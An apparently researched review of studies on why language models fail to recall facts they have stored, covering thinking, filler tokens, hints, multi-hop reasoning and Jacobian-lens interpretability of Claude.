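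Two of the ten tasks test whether a fact is *encoded*, meaning stored in the weights. Both give the model the fact's original context, a passage averaging about 116 words that stops just before the answer. In one task the model continues the passage, and in the other it answers a question about the fact. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either task. Thinking is switched off so that the model can't work out the answer in writing.

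For a fact to count as *known*, the model has to pass four questions without the passage. Two ask for the answer in the direction of the original text, one in wording close to Wikipedia's and one in everyday language, and two ask in reverse. The other four tasks are multiple-choice versions of these questions. Combining the results gives five profiles, shown here with the percentage of facts in each for three of the models:

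| Profile | Encoded | Known | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | yes | only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | yes | no | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Encoding failure | no | no | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |
| Inference without encoding | no | only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

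Calderon and colleagues report that the frontier models they tested, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, encoded 95–98 per cent of the facts but failed to recall 25–33 per cent of them without thinking (26–34 per cent in the detailed results). Most of these models' wrong answers therefore concerned facts they had stored. Small models more often lacked the fact altogether. The smallest, Gemma 3 1B, failed to encode 85 per cent of the facts, compared with 23 per cent for Gemma 3 27B.

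The size of the gap depends partly on the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four questions. A model with an 80 per cent chance of passing each test, independently of the others, would encode 96 per cent of the facts and know 41 per cent, even though all the tests were equally hard. Real results on the same fact are not independent, so the definitions distort the gap less than this, but the effect still matters. GPT-5 passed both questions in the original direction for 83 per cent of the facts it had encoded, and all four questions for only about 65 per cent. The share of stored facts that it "can't recall" is therefore 17 per cent or about 35 per cent, depending on whether the reversed questions count.

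A model could also pass the encoding test by guessing if the passage gives the answer away. Calderon and colleagues tried to select facts that are not easy to guess from the passage. Gemma 3 1B, a small model, received the same passages and encoded only 14 per cent of the facts, which suggests that most answers are not obvious from the text alone. A stronger model could probably infer more of them.

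Rare facts show most clearly that a model can store a fact and still fail to recall it. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages with those from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 per cent of the popular facts and 94.5 per cent of the rare ones, a difference of 5 points. It directly recalled 84.6 per cent of the popular facts it had encoded but only 63.3 per cent of the rare ones, a difference of 21 points. Earlier research mostly attributed errors about obscure subjects to a lack of storage capacity. That explanation still fits small models, which had encoded far fewer of the rare facts.

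Reversed questions were harder for 12 of the 13 models. On facts it had encoded, GPT-5 answered 74 per cent of the reversed questions, compared with 83 per cent of the direct ones. This is a mild form of the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" can't say what B is. But when the questions were multiple-choice, nine models did better on the reversed questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. A model that had stored no link from the bassist to the band should also have had trouble picking the band from a list, so the models seem to have stored the link but failed to produce the answer.

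Rephrasing made the least difference. Calderon and colleagues compared the two wordings in 104 statistical tests and found no significant effect. A model may still recall a particular fact under one wording and not the other, since the totals can match even when the recalled facts differ. But these questions were carefully written, each with one clear answer, and rewording questions like these is unlikely to recover much.

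In models trained to use it, thinking recovered 40–65 per cent of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and less than 20 per cent of those that were not encoded. For the recovered facts, the barrier was compute. Running the whole test on a frontier model costs about $500, or less without the multiple-choice questions. The results apply to single facts from Wikipedia, which developers are especially likely to include in training data. The encoded share could be much lower for other material.

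Comparing multiple-choice with open questions can also help diagnose damage from later training. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model received further training on questions from a single subject area. The model's share of exactly correct answers on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, then fell from 65 to 44 per cent, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. This is weaker evidence than WikiProfile's because the multiple-choice tests asked about different facts, so they can't show that the model still recognised the answers it had stopped giving.

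### Words a model recognises but does not produce

People with a word on the tip of the tongue can't produce it, but they would recognise it at once and can often guess its first letter. Xia and colleagues looked for something similar in language models, using 2,406 dictionary definitions, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese. They reworded the definitions so that the models couldn't simply match a dictionary entry, and accepted suitable synonyms as correct. Each of six models made 21 attempts at every word, one always taking the most probable token and 20 drawn at random. Depending on the model, all 21 attempts failed for 15–29 per cent of the English words and 57–72 per cent of the Chinese ones.

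One definition described the belief that a country should run its foreign relations alone, without consulting others. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times. Given four options, it correctly picked "unilateralism" whatever their order. Without options, it produced "unilateralism" in 20 out of 20 samples when told that the word begins with u, but in none when given no letter or a wrong one.

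The case is unusually clear, but the model recognised most of the words it failed on. Xia and colleagues counted a word as recognised if the model picked it in at least three of four orderings, and as unrecognised if it picked it in at most one. Recognised failures outnumbered unrecognised ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese.

These ratios overstate what the models had stored, because a model can use a good definition to choose the best option without having linked the word to it. To measure this effect, Xia and colleagues replaced the right answer with a decoy, a real word that came close to the definition but didn't fit it. In four of the models, the decoy passed the same three-out-of-four test in 28–41 per cent of cases. With the right answer restored, the models chose it 48–61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy. Inference could explain a good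 part of the recognition, though probably not all of it.

Stricter tests lower the ratios. When all the wrong options were close to the definition, the ratios fell to 5.7 to 1 in English and 3.2 to 1 in Chinese. Requiring four of the models both to pick the word and to define it correctly when they saw it lowered their ratios from 10.0 to 3.9 in English and from 4.3 to 1.7 in Chinese. On the harshest count, which treats every doubtful case as unrecognised, the English ratio is still 1.7 to 1, but most of the Chinese failures are unrecognised. Multiple choice alone is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has stored.

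The hint is a better test because the model has to produce the word itself. A model that failed to produce a word 21 times might still produce it on the next try, so Xia and colleagues first gave the models another 20 attempts without a hint as a baseline. They then gave them 20 attempts with the correct first letter, or the first character in Chinese. In a third condition, they gave the models a wrong letter or character.

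| What the model received | English words produced | Chinese words produced |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompt again | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| The correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| A wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

Giving the correct first letter raised production by 50 points in English, and giving the correct first character raised it by 30 in Chinese. A wrong hint lowered production below the baseline, so the benefit came from the hint's content rather than from having a hint. The gain was smaller in Chinese even though a first character reveals more of a word than a first letter does. But the two sets of words differ in difficulty and source, so the comparison between languages doesn't mean much.

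### Whether the hint gives the answer away

A correct answer after a hint may be a guess. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who is asked which city hosted the 1900 Olympics and told that its name starts with P. That person could guess Paris without knowing the fact.

Xia and colleagues ruled out some versions of this objection. One is that several words fit the definition and the letter only shows which one the examiner has in mind. Three annotators checked the English failures by hand and confirmed that 330 of 640 definitions fit only one word. On those, the gain was 50.5 points, almost the same as overall. Another version is that the letter helps by shortening the list of possible words. If so, rare first letters should help much more than common ones, but the success rate rose only from 56 per cent for the third of words with the most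 competitors to 65 per cent for the third with the fewest.

The models also received definitions of invented words. Given the first letter as a hint, they produced the invented word in none of 1,600 English cases and one of 1,596 Chinese cases, so they were not assembling answers letter by letter. But the prompt asked for a real word, and a model that searched its vocabulary for a word that fit both the definition and the letter would also miss invented words. The result that is hardest to explain by such a search comes from decoys that were real words. For definitions that a decoy fit as well as the right answer did, the English models produced the right answer in 62 per cent of cases when given its first letter, and the decoy in 33 per cent when given the decoy's first letter. This comparison covers only 44 definitions, and in Chinese there was no real difference.

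It is thus still unclear whether the model retrieves the word or searches for it, but both accounts explain its failure to produce the word in much the same way. In both, the model has only partial access to the word. It has stored the word and enough of its meaning to match it to the definition, but it rarely finds the word from the definition alone.

Sok and colleagues tested hints on factual questions by writing the first token of the right answer at the start of the model's reply and letting the model continue. Since a token can be a whole word, they concentrated on answers of at least two tokens. Across 16 models and three sets of English questions, the hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. It also spoiled some correct answers, but in every model it corrected more than three times as many answers as it spoiled. A random token lowered accuracy in every model, and a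 plausible wrong token lowered it in the two Llama models they checked.

This seems to conflict with a smaller check by Xia and colleagues, in which giving a model the correct first letter or digit recovered only 2 per cent of failures on facts outside the dictionary. Their 300 facts were capitals, chemical elements and products of two-digit numbers, and knowing the first digit of a product helps little with the multiplication. They also counted only questions a model had failed 21 times, while Sok and colleagues counted every question it got wrong once. A first token, which averages three to four characters, is also a bigger hint than a first letter. These differences may well explain the gap, though neither experiment tested them directly.

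To separate the information in the hint from what the model already holds, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer, such as one whose answer is Paris and one whose answer is London. They ran each question once with the first token of its correct answer and once with the first token of its partner's, so the answer to the Paris question could begin with "P" in one run and "L" in the other. The main comparison included only tokens to which the model had assigned about equal probability before the hint, and only questions for which the correct token was not among the model's top candidates. If the hint only supplied information, the model should continue both beginnings with equal confidence.

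The four models in this test dropped their original answer about as often after the wrong token as after the right one, so following a hint doesn't show that a model knew the answer. But in 60–67 per cent of cases they continued more confidently from the right token than from the wrong one, where chance would give 50. The models therefore held some information that favoured the right answer, though perhaps not much. A loose association between the 1900 Olympics and France would be enough to favour Paris, and few people would call that knowing the host city.

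A test without hints also supports the view that the model stores these facts. Sok and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from Llama 3.1 8B, with the model reasoning in writing before each one. At least one answer was right for 77 per cent of the errors that the hint had corrected, compared with 59 per cent of all errors. The two methods tend to recover the same facts, although only the hint gives the model information about the answer.

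Whoever gives the hint in a hint test must already know the answer. The test is therefore useful for checking whether a model has stored a particular fact, but of little use for learning that fact from the model. Sok and colleagues tried to get around this by starting the reply with each of 36 possible first characters and keeping the version that the model scored highest. One of the versions was correct for two-thirds of the questions, but the method gained little because the model usually scored its own wrong beginning higher than the right one.

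### Asking the model why it failed

A simpler approach would be to ask the model whether it doesn't know a word or just can't recall it. Xia and colleagues let the models reply "TOT" for a word on the tip of the tongue or "DK" for a word they didn't know. They asked right after rejecting the model's wrong answer, to make sure the question was about the intended word. The odds of a "TOT" reply were nearly the same for words the model recognised in the multiple-choice test as for words it didn't (odds ratio 1.06, margin of error 0.75 to 1.50). Qwen2.5-72B answered "DK" for "unilateralism", even though it had picked that word from the list every time.

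How often a model reports such a state depends mostly on the model and on how it is asked. In a wider test of 14 models, the number of "TOT" replies to the English definitions ranged from 4 to 1,468, while the number of recognised failures varied only by a factor of four. Llama 3.1 70B gave 10 such replies when asked in a new conversation. When asked right after a rejected answer, it gave many more, claiming the state for 78 per cent of its recognised failures, but these reports were no better.

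Repeated sampling gives a better warning that an answer is wrong than the model's confidence rating does. When Xia and colleagues compared a word that a model failed to name with one it named correctly, the 20 answers sampled for the failed word were more scattered about 73 to 81 per cent of the time. The model's rating of how confident it was of recognising the word did hardly better than chance. But neither scattered answers nor any other signal the researchers tried reliably distinguished words the model could recognise from words it couldn't.

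## Giving the model more time to think

If a recall failure is due to too little compute, a model that gets a question wrong when it answers immediately should get the same question right after some thinking, with the same weights. This is easy to test because many recent models let users turn thinking on and off. A gain is harder to interpret, because thinking adds computation but may also produce text that cues the answer, in which case a short cue in the prompt might have worked just as well.

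### Why a single pass runs out of steps

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process all the tokens of a text in parallel, one layer after another. A result computed in layer 20 can affect layer 21 but not layer 10, so the number of layers limits how many sequential steps the model can take in one pass through the network, however long the question is. Writing gets around this limit because each token the last layer produces becomes input to the first layer in the next pass.

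Suppose someone swaps five cups around, two at a time, and a model has to work out from a list of the swaps where each cup ends up. It could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine those results in pairs, and so on, which takes about ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and twenty for a million. But the model has a fixed number of layers, so this method fails if the list is long enough. A model that can write can instead note the order of the cups after each swap. Theorists widely believe, but have not proved, that no parallel shortcut would let a fixed number of layers handle lists of every length. They believe the same about an example in *Let Me Think!* (2025), which asks whether a chain of links joins two points in a network.

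Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do any computation that takes T logic gates if it writes T intermediate tokens and its embeddings grow slightly with the length of the input. Any computation on bits can be broken down into such gates, each of which applies AND, OR or NOT to earlier results. A transformer that has to answer at once can do only what a fixed number of parallel rounds allows. Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on tasks such as working out the combined effect of several shuffles. Those that wrote out their steps needed only a few layers, while those that didn't needed many more or failed altogether.

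The proof shows that suitable weights exist. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), which contains similar results, warns that training may not find them. It also shows that writing only a few steps adds little, and that many sequential problems may need a number of steps proportional to the length of the input.

None of this gives a reason to expect that thinking would help a model recall whom a singer married. Looking up one fact takes little computation, and even a small model has about thirty layers to do it in.

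### Questions with nothing to work out

Thinking helps with such questions anyway. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that can run with thinking on or off: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. One set of 1,000 questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a benchmark of difficult trivia, and the other from EntityQuestions, which uses fixed templates. The researchers chose four templates with many possible answers, asking who wrote a book, whom a person married, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician.

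They drew 100 answers to each question in each mode and compared pass@k for every k up to 100. Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets, and the gap often widened as k increased. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k nearly doubled at some values of k. If thinking had only made likely answers more likely, the two curves should have converged as k grew. Studies of mathematics and programming have often found such convergence when comparing models before and after reasoning training.

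Gekhman and colleagues conclude that thinking lets the model reach answers that are "effectively unreachable" without it. A hundred failed attempts in a row rule out only success rates above about 3 per cent, so some of these answers might still appear in a few thousand attempts without thinking, though that possibility hardly matters to a user.

To compare models, they summarise the two curves in one number:

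Ω = Σ k · (on_k − off_k) / off_k ÷ Σ k

In this formula, on_k and off_k are pass@k with thinking on and off, and both sums run from k = 1 to 100. Each term is the relative gain at k attempts, and values of k above 70 get about half of the total weight. Weaker models gained more by this measure, partly because it uses relative gains. A rise from 10 to 20 per cent counts as a gain of 100 per cent, while a rise from 50 to 60 per cent counts as a gain of only 20 per cent.

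More time to think clearly helped models answer single-step questions, and splitting a question into steps can't explain that gain. About 90 per cent of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified are labelled as involving a single step. Gekhman and colleagues compared these with the questions labelled as needing reasoning or more than one step, and found no sign that thinking helped more with the complex ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it may not have helped with the complex questions at all. There were few complex questions, so the margins of error are wide and the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

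### Thinking without content

One possible explanation is that the extra tokens help regardless of their content. To test this on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's thoughts with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and then had the model answer. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy on the first attempt rose from 20.6 per cent without thinking to 26.2 per cent with the repeated sentence. On EntityQuestions, it rose from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent.

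The model may simply answer better in thinking mode, for instance because its training included more examples in that mode. To check this, Gekhman and colleagues wrote "Let me think." only once. The model was still in thinking mode and still had no useful text, but it did worse on both sets than with the long version, so the difference between the two versions must come from length.

One of their examples is the year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without thinking, the model answered 2019. With thinking, it gave the correct year, 2018, though its thoughts only restated the question and planned a web search that it couldn't carry out. The model also answered 2018 with the long filler, but not with the single sentence.

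On SimpleQA-Verified, the gains from adding filler grew unevenly up to about 2,048 tokens, then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. No amount of filler matched real thinking.

Theory suggests that filler helps a model by giving it extra positions, each with its own activations, where it can do more work in parallel. Gekhman and colleagues instead suggest that filler lets a model get around the depth of a single pass, but filler is the same whatever the model computes, so it carries nothing from the top layer back to the bottom. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that the extra width these positions provide can let a transformer compute more, but adds no sequential steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, likewise found that filler adds width, while running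 the same layers repeatedly adds depth.

Models' ability to use filler seems fairly new. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) found no benefit from replacing a model's written reasoning with rows of dots. According to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler either, although small transformers could learn to use dots after special training. By late 2025, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) reported a gain. When Claude Opus 4.5 answered competition maths problems without written reasoning, counting before the answer raised its accuracy from 45 to 51 per cent.

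Filler can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to computation. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Qwen3-235B got about 90 per cent of a set of multiplications right, but almost none when the filler was the names of animals or fruits, because it wrote long texts instead of short answers. Tests of filler should therefore include several kinds and check the form of the replies as well as the score.

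### Facts that serve as cues

When a model thinks about a simple question, it rarely derives the answer. It lists candidates, describes a search plan or mentions related facts. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts help the model find the answer, much as the category names helped Tulving and Pearlstone's students. They call this factual priming.

To test this, they had another model extract the facts from each set of thoughts, then removed any that repeated the question or gave away either the correct answer or the answer the model had settled on. They gave the remaining list to Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking switched off, and this recovered most of the gain in pass@k. Meaningless text of the same length did considerably worse, so the benefit came from the content of the facts and not just the added length. When the list replaced the thoughts in thinking mode, the model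 did as well on EntityQuestions as with its full thoughts, using a fraction of the computation.

When asked to name the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, the model answered incorrectly. When allowed to think, it listed all ten kings in order. Gekhman and colleagues removed the statement that named the tenth king and gave the model the rest. With thinking off, it then correctly answered Birendra. When they replaced the list with meaningless text, it named a different king.

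The filter left in facts that mentioned the right answer without connecting it to the question, and a name already in the text is easier to pick than one the model must recall. Gekhman and colleagues therefore ran a stricter version that removed every fact containing the answer. The benefit shrank but did not disappear. Facts without the answer can still narrow the choice, as a list of nine kings helps identify the tenth, but any good cue does that.

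Unlike the first-letter hint, this cue comes from the model itself, so nobody has to know the answer in advance. But the model may invent the facts. Gekhman and colleagues checked every extracted fact with a web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, the model answered correctly 41.4 per cent of the time when all the facts in its thoughts were correct, and 26.4 per cent of the time when at least one was wrong. On EntityQuestions the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent.

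Hard questions probably cause both invented facts and wrong answers, which would produce such a gap even if the invented facts did not lead to the wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared correct and faulty thoughts about the same question, using only questions with at least ten of each. They plotted the success rate after faulty thoughts against the rate after correct ones. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. If faulty thoughts had no effect, the slope should be about 1. Noise could account for some of the difference, because estimating rates from so few samples flattens a fitted line. Faulty thoughts plausibly lower the success rate, but the size of the effect is uncertain and smaller than the raw percentages suggest.

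### How much is computation and how much is a better cue

The first-attempt results for Gemini 2.5 Flash give a rough idea of the proportions:

| What comes before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (thinking off) | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think.", repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own thoughts | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Own thoughts, only those that contain facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
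| Own thoughts, only those whose facts are all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

On these figures, meaningless filler produces about three-quarters of the gain from thinking on SimpleQA-Verified and nearly nine-tenths on EntityQuestions. The last three rows leave out 25 and 39 of the 1,000 questions, respectively. Even if the model had answered all of those correctly after thinking, filler would still account for more than 60 per cent of the gain. Part of filler's gain may come from the switch to thinking mode rather than from computation.

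When the model gets many attempts, the facts matter more than the filler. The list of facts recovers most of the gain from real thinking, while filler of any length falls short of it. This makes sense if filler mainly helps with answers the model could already reach, while different thoughts bring up different facts and lead to answers it would otherwise hardly ever give. The two contributions can't simply be added together, because a list of facts is also extra text. The experiments on filler and facts covered only one model, and the proportions could differ in others.

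The last row of the table suggests a way to improve answers, but it relies on a web search to check the facts, and someone who can search the web could often look up the answer directly.

Either way, the barrier is compute, since the model produces its own cues by computing. But cues can be reused, so once someone has found a list of facts that works for a question, the model can answer the question without thinking when given that list.

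### When each fact is accessible but the combination is not

Answering "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" requires two facts: whom Russ married and where that person was born. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained four models, including GPT-4o, on such facts about invented characters, so that no model could have seen the combined answer before. The models could state each fact, and they usually combined two when they wrote down the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even though their training included direct answers to the same kind of question about 450 other sets of characters.

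Balesni and colleagues suggest that the name linking the two facts has to serve as both an output and an input. The model learned from one fact to produce "Hay" when given "Russ", and from the other to produce a city when given "Hay". In a single pass, it never receives "Hay" as input, and the internal representation that would make it write the name may not help it look up the city. If the model writes the name first, the name becomes an input it can use to look up the city.

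The models partly succeeded in some cases. When the second fact was a real one from the model's original training, such as who created a programming language, about 20 per cent of the direct answers were right. Asked about those second facts separately, the models got about 65 per cent right. They also beat chance when both new facts appeared together in a training document or in the prompt.

Experiments with models trained from scratch have since narrowed down the cause. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about single facts but about 1 per cent of two-step questions. When the researchers added statements combining facts about some of the people to the training text, accuracy on new two-step questions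 about those people rose to as much as 76 per cent. For everyone else, it stayed at 1 or 2 per cent in all nine versions of the experiment.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied the internals of an eight-layer network with the same problem. When the network answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only pass it on. The upper layers therefore never learn to look up such facts, though they must look up the second fact when a question combines two. Zhang and colleagues then built a version that ran the same four layers twice, so the layers that looked up the first fact could also look up the second. This network combined facts that the ordinary one could not.

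Increasing a model's size helps, but slowly. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models that recalled single birth years almost perfectly mostly did little better than random guessing on two-step versions of the questions. Only the largest model, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50 per cent accuracy, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of background text came before the question.

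The leading commercial models are well beyond this. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (January 2026), Greenblatt asked models for direct answers to questions such as which element's atomic number equals Colorado's number of seats in the House of Representatives. He chose the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5 per cent.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
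|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns thinking off, so Greenblatt wrote the start of its reply himself and counted any answer that came with visible thinking as wrong. He acknowledges a small chance that some thinking went undetected. Some of the errors may also be failures to recall a single fact, since Opus 4 rose to 52 per cent on two-step questions about better-known facts. *Composition Collapse* (2026) uses a stricter standard and counts errors as failures to combine facts only after tests have shown that the model can reliably access both facts.

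The gain from filler shows that the number of layers was often not the obstacle. Filler adds no sequential steps, so if it enables Gemini 3 Pro to answer a three-step question, the three steps must already fit into its layers. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the open models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. With filler, the intermediate results appeared in the same order across the layers as in an ordinary pass, but were spread over more positions. One task was to add two numbers that the models had to recall, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. When the models got the sum wrong, their activations typically contained both numbers but not the total.

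For most of these questions, the model needs only a little more compute to combine two facts, because writing one intermediate name is usually enough.

### Telling a recalled answer from an inferred one

A model that answers correctly after thinking may have recalled the fact or worked it out from others. Calderon and colleagues used a storage test that can help separate the two. They count a success with thinking as recall if the model passed the test and as inference if it failed, though the test may have missed some stored facts. Thinking helped far more often with stored facts than with the others, so inference probably explains only a minority of its successes in this study.

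The choice of question can also help distinguish recall from inference. The year of Pennington's induction doesn't follow from anything else the model is likely to know, so a correct answer is either recall or a lucky guess, and repeated sampling can make luck unlikely. If an answer follows from facts in the model's thoughts, the model may have recalled it or inferred it. A correct answer without any thoughts is ambiguous too, because the model may have combined facts within a single pass.

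The opposite mistake is to treat recall as inference. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born can answer correctly by working out the year, or because it has often seen her name near "United States". In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues exclude questions whose starting point and answer may have appeared together in training. This requires some knowledge of the training text, which most developers keep private. Testing models on invented facts avoids the problem, but Balesni and colleagues' results suggest that models combine newly taught facts less well than old ones, so a failure with invented facts may be weak evidence of how well a model combines facts from its original training.

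## Finding out what a model can report about its own processing

A correct answer doesn't show how a model reached it, and asking the model may not help. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it used two parallel paths, but its explanation described carrying the 1. In other cases, a model's report does match its processing. To tell these cases apart, we need to know which parts of a model's processing its reports can draw on. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used a theory from neuroscience to guide their search for those parts in Anthropic's Claude models.

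### Global workspace theory

Global workspace theory, which goes back to Bernard Baars in 1988, explains why people can report only a small part of what their brains do. According to the theory, the brain's many specialised systems, for vision, language, movement and so on, work in parallel and mostly in isolation. Only a few of their results enter the global workspace, a shared channel with limited capacity that makes them available to every system. The person can then talk about this information, hold it in mind and reason with it. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the version they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux, in which information enters the workspace abruptly. A stimulus slightly too weak to notice causes a brief wave of local activity, while one just strong enough to notice sets off a lasting response across much of the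 brain.

The theory is about access, meaning availability for report, reasoning and the control of action. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether access comes with any experience. It wasn't obvious that a language model would have a workspace, since a transformer lacks the brain's separate regions and the feedback loops that sustain brain activity. Gurnee and colleagues started from one property, that people can put the workspace's contents into words, and searched Claude for representations that had it. Then they tested whether those representations had the workspace's other properties.

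### How the Jacobian lens works

At each token position, the layers of a transformer share one list of numbers, the residual stream. Each layer reads the list and adds to the numbers in it. After the last layer, a fixed table of weights, W_U, converts the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In the middle layers, the list isn't yet in a form that this table can convert well. The Jacobian lens estimates which words a list from a middle layer would tend to make the model output.

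The derivation starts with the effect of a small change. Let h_ℓ,t be the list at layer ℓ and position t, and add a tiny amount δ to it. The lists at the final layer then change as well, both at position t and at later positions t′. If δ is small enough, the change is proportional to it:

change in h_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) · δ

The expression in brackets is a Jacobian matrix, a table in which each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final list changes when one number in the middle list changes.

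The slopes from a single prompt mix two things, the general tendency of an activation to make the model say a word and whatever the model happens to be doing with it in that prompt. Averaging separates them. Suppose that raising one number in the list raises the score of "spider" with a slope of 3 in one prompt and 1 in another. The average is 2, so the lens keeps the connection. If another number has a slope of 3 in one prompt and −3 in the other, the average is 0 and the connection disappears. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over positions and over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text:

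J_ℓ = average of (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) over all prompts, all t and all t′ ≥ t

Because t′ can come after t, the lens also picks up words that the model might say later.

The last step turns the result into words. To read an activation h, one multiplies it by J_ℓ, rescales it in the way the model normally does before its output (norm), and applies W_U:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and sorting them gives a ranked list of words. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and applies W_U directly. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer with a small reproduction, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using a sentence about the animal that spins webs. The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

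The same mathematics gives each token its own pattern of activation, which makes the model more likely to output that token. Researchers can measure how much of the "spider" pattern and the "ant" pattern an activation contains, then swap the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. The swap tests whether the model uses what the lens shows, because the readout could be a by-product of a computation that happens elsewhere.

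### Swapping one word for another

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the "Soccer" pattern with the "Rugby" pattern, the model reported it had thought of rugby. This result alone is not very surprising, because the lens selects patterns for their effect on the model's output.

Swapping a word that the model never outputs is more informative. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In another experiment, the same swap of China in place of France changed the model's answers for a country's capital to Beijing, its language to Chinese and its continent to Asia. Several different computations must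 have used the same representation of the country.

The swaps often failed, though, and some kinds failed more than others:

| What the researchers swapped | Test | How often the new answer appeared |
|---|---|---|
| The item the model was about to name | 14 categories, such as sports and animals | 88%, counting the top five words |
| The unspoken step in a two-step question | 50 prompts | 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, 54% in Haiku 4.5 |
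| The subject of 16 kinds of question | 192 trials | 40%, or 53% at double strength |

In the last test, most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the readout. Countries were the easiest to swap and number words the hardest. Either Claude handles small numbers outside the workspace, or its representations of them don't match the patterns for number words.

In the spider experiment, the swap might have changed the answer directly, without affecting any reasoning, if the "spider" pattern contained a little of the "8" pattern. Swapping the middle step and swapping the answer should then take effect at the same depth. Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the middle step took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent, so the model was using "spider" before it had computed "8".

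They also measured how much of Claude's representation of a concept is in this reportable form. For each concept, they recorded the activations after the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. A combination of 16 word patterns accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in the result. Swapping this small part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest, rescaled to the same strength, did so in 5 per cent, and in none when they also kept the swap from changing the word patterns in later layers. Most of what Claude represents about a concept is therefore in a form that its reports don't use directly.

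### The same knowledge, reported in one task and automatic in another

The clearest evidence on access comes from an experiment with short passages whose language is obvious but never stated. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a Spanish passage with one of several tasks and swapped the patterns for "Spanish" and "French" at the question's tokens.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
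| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

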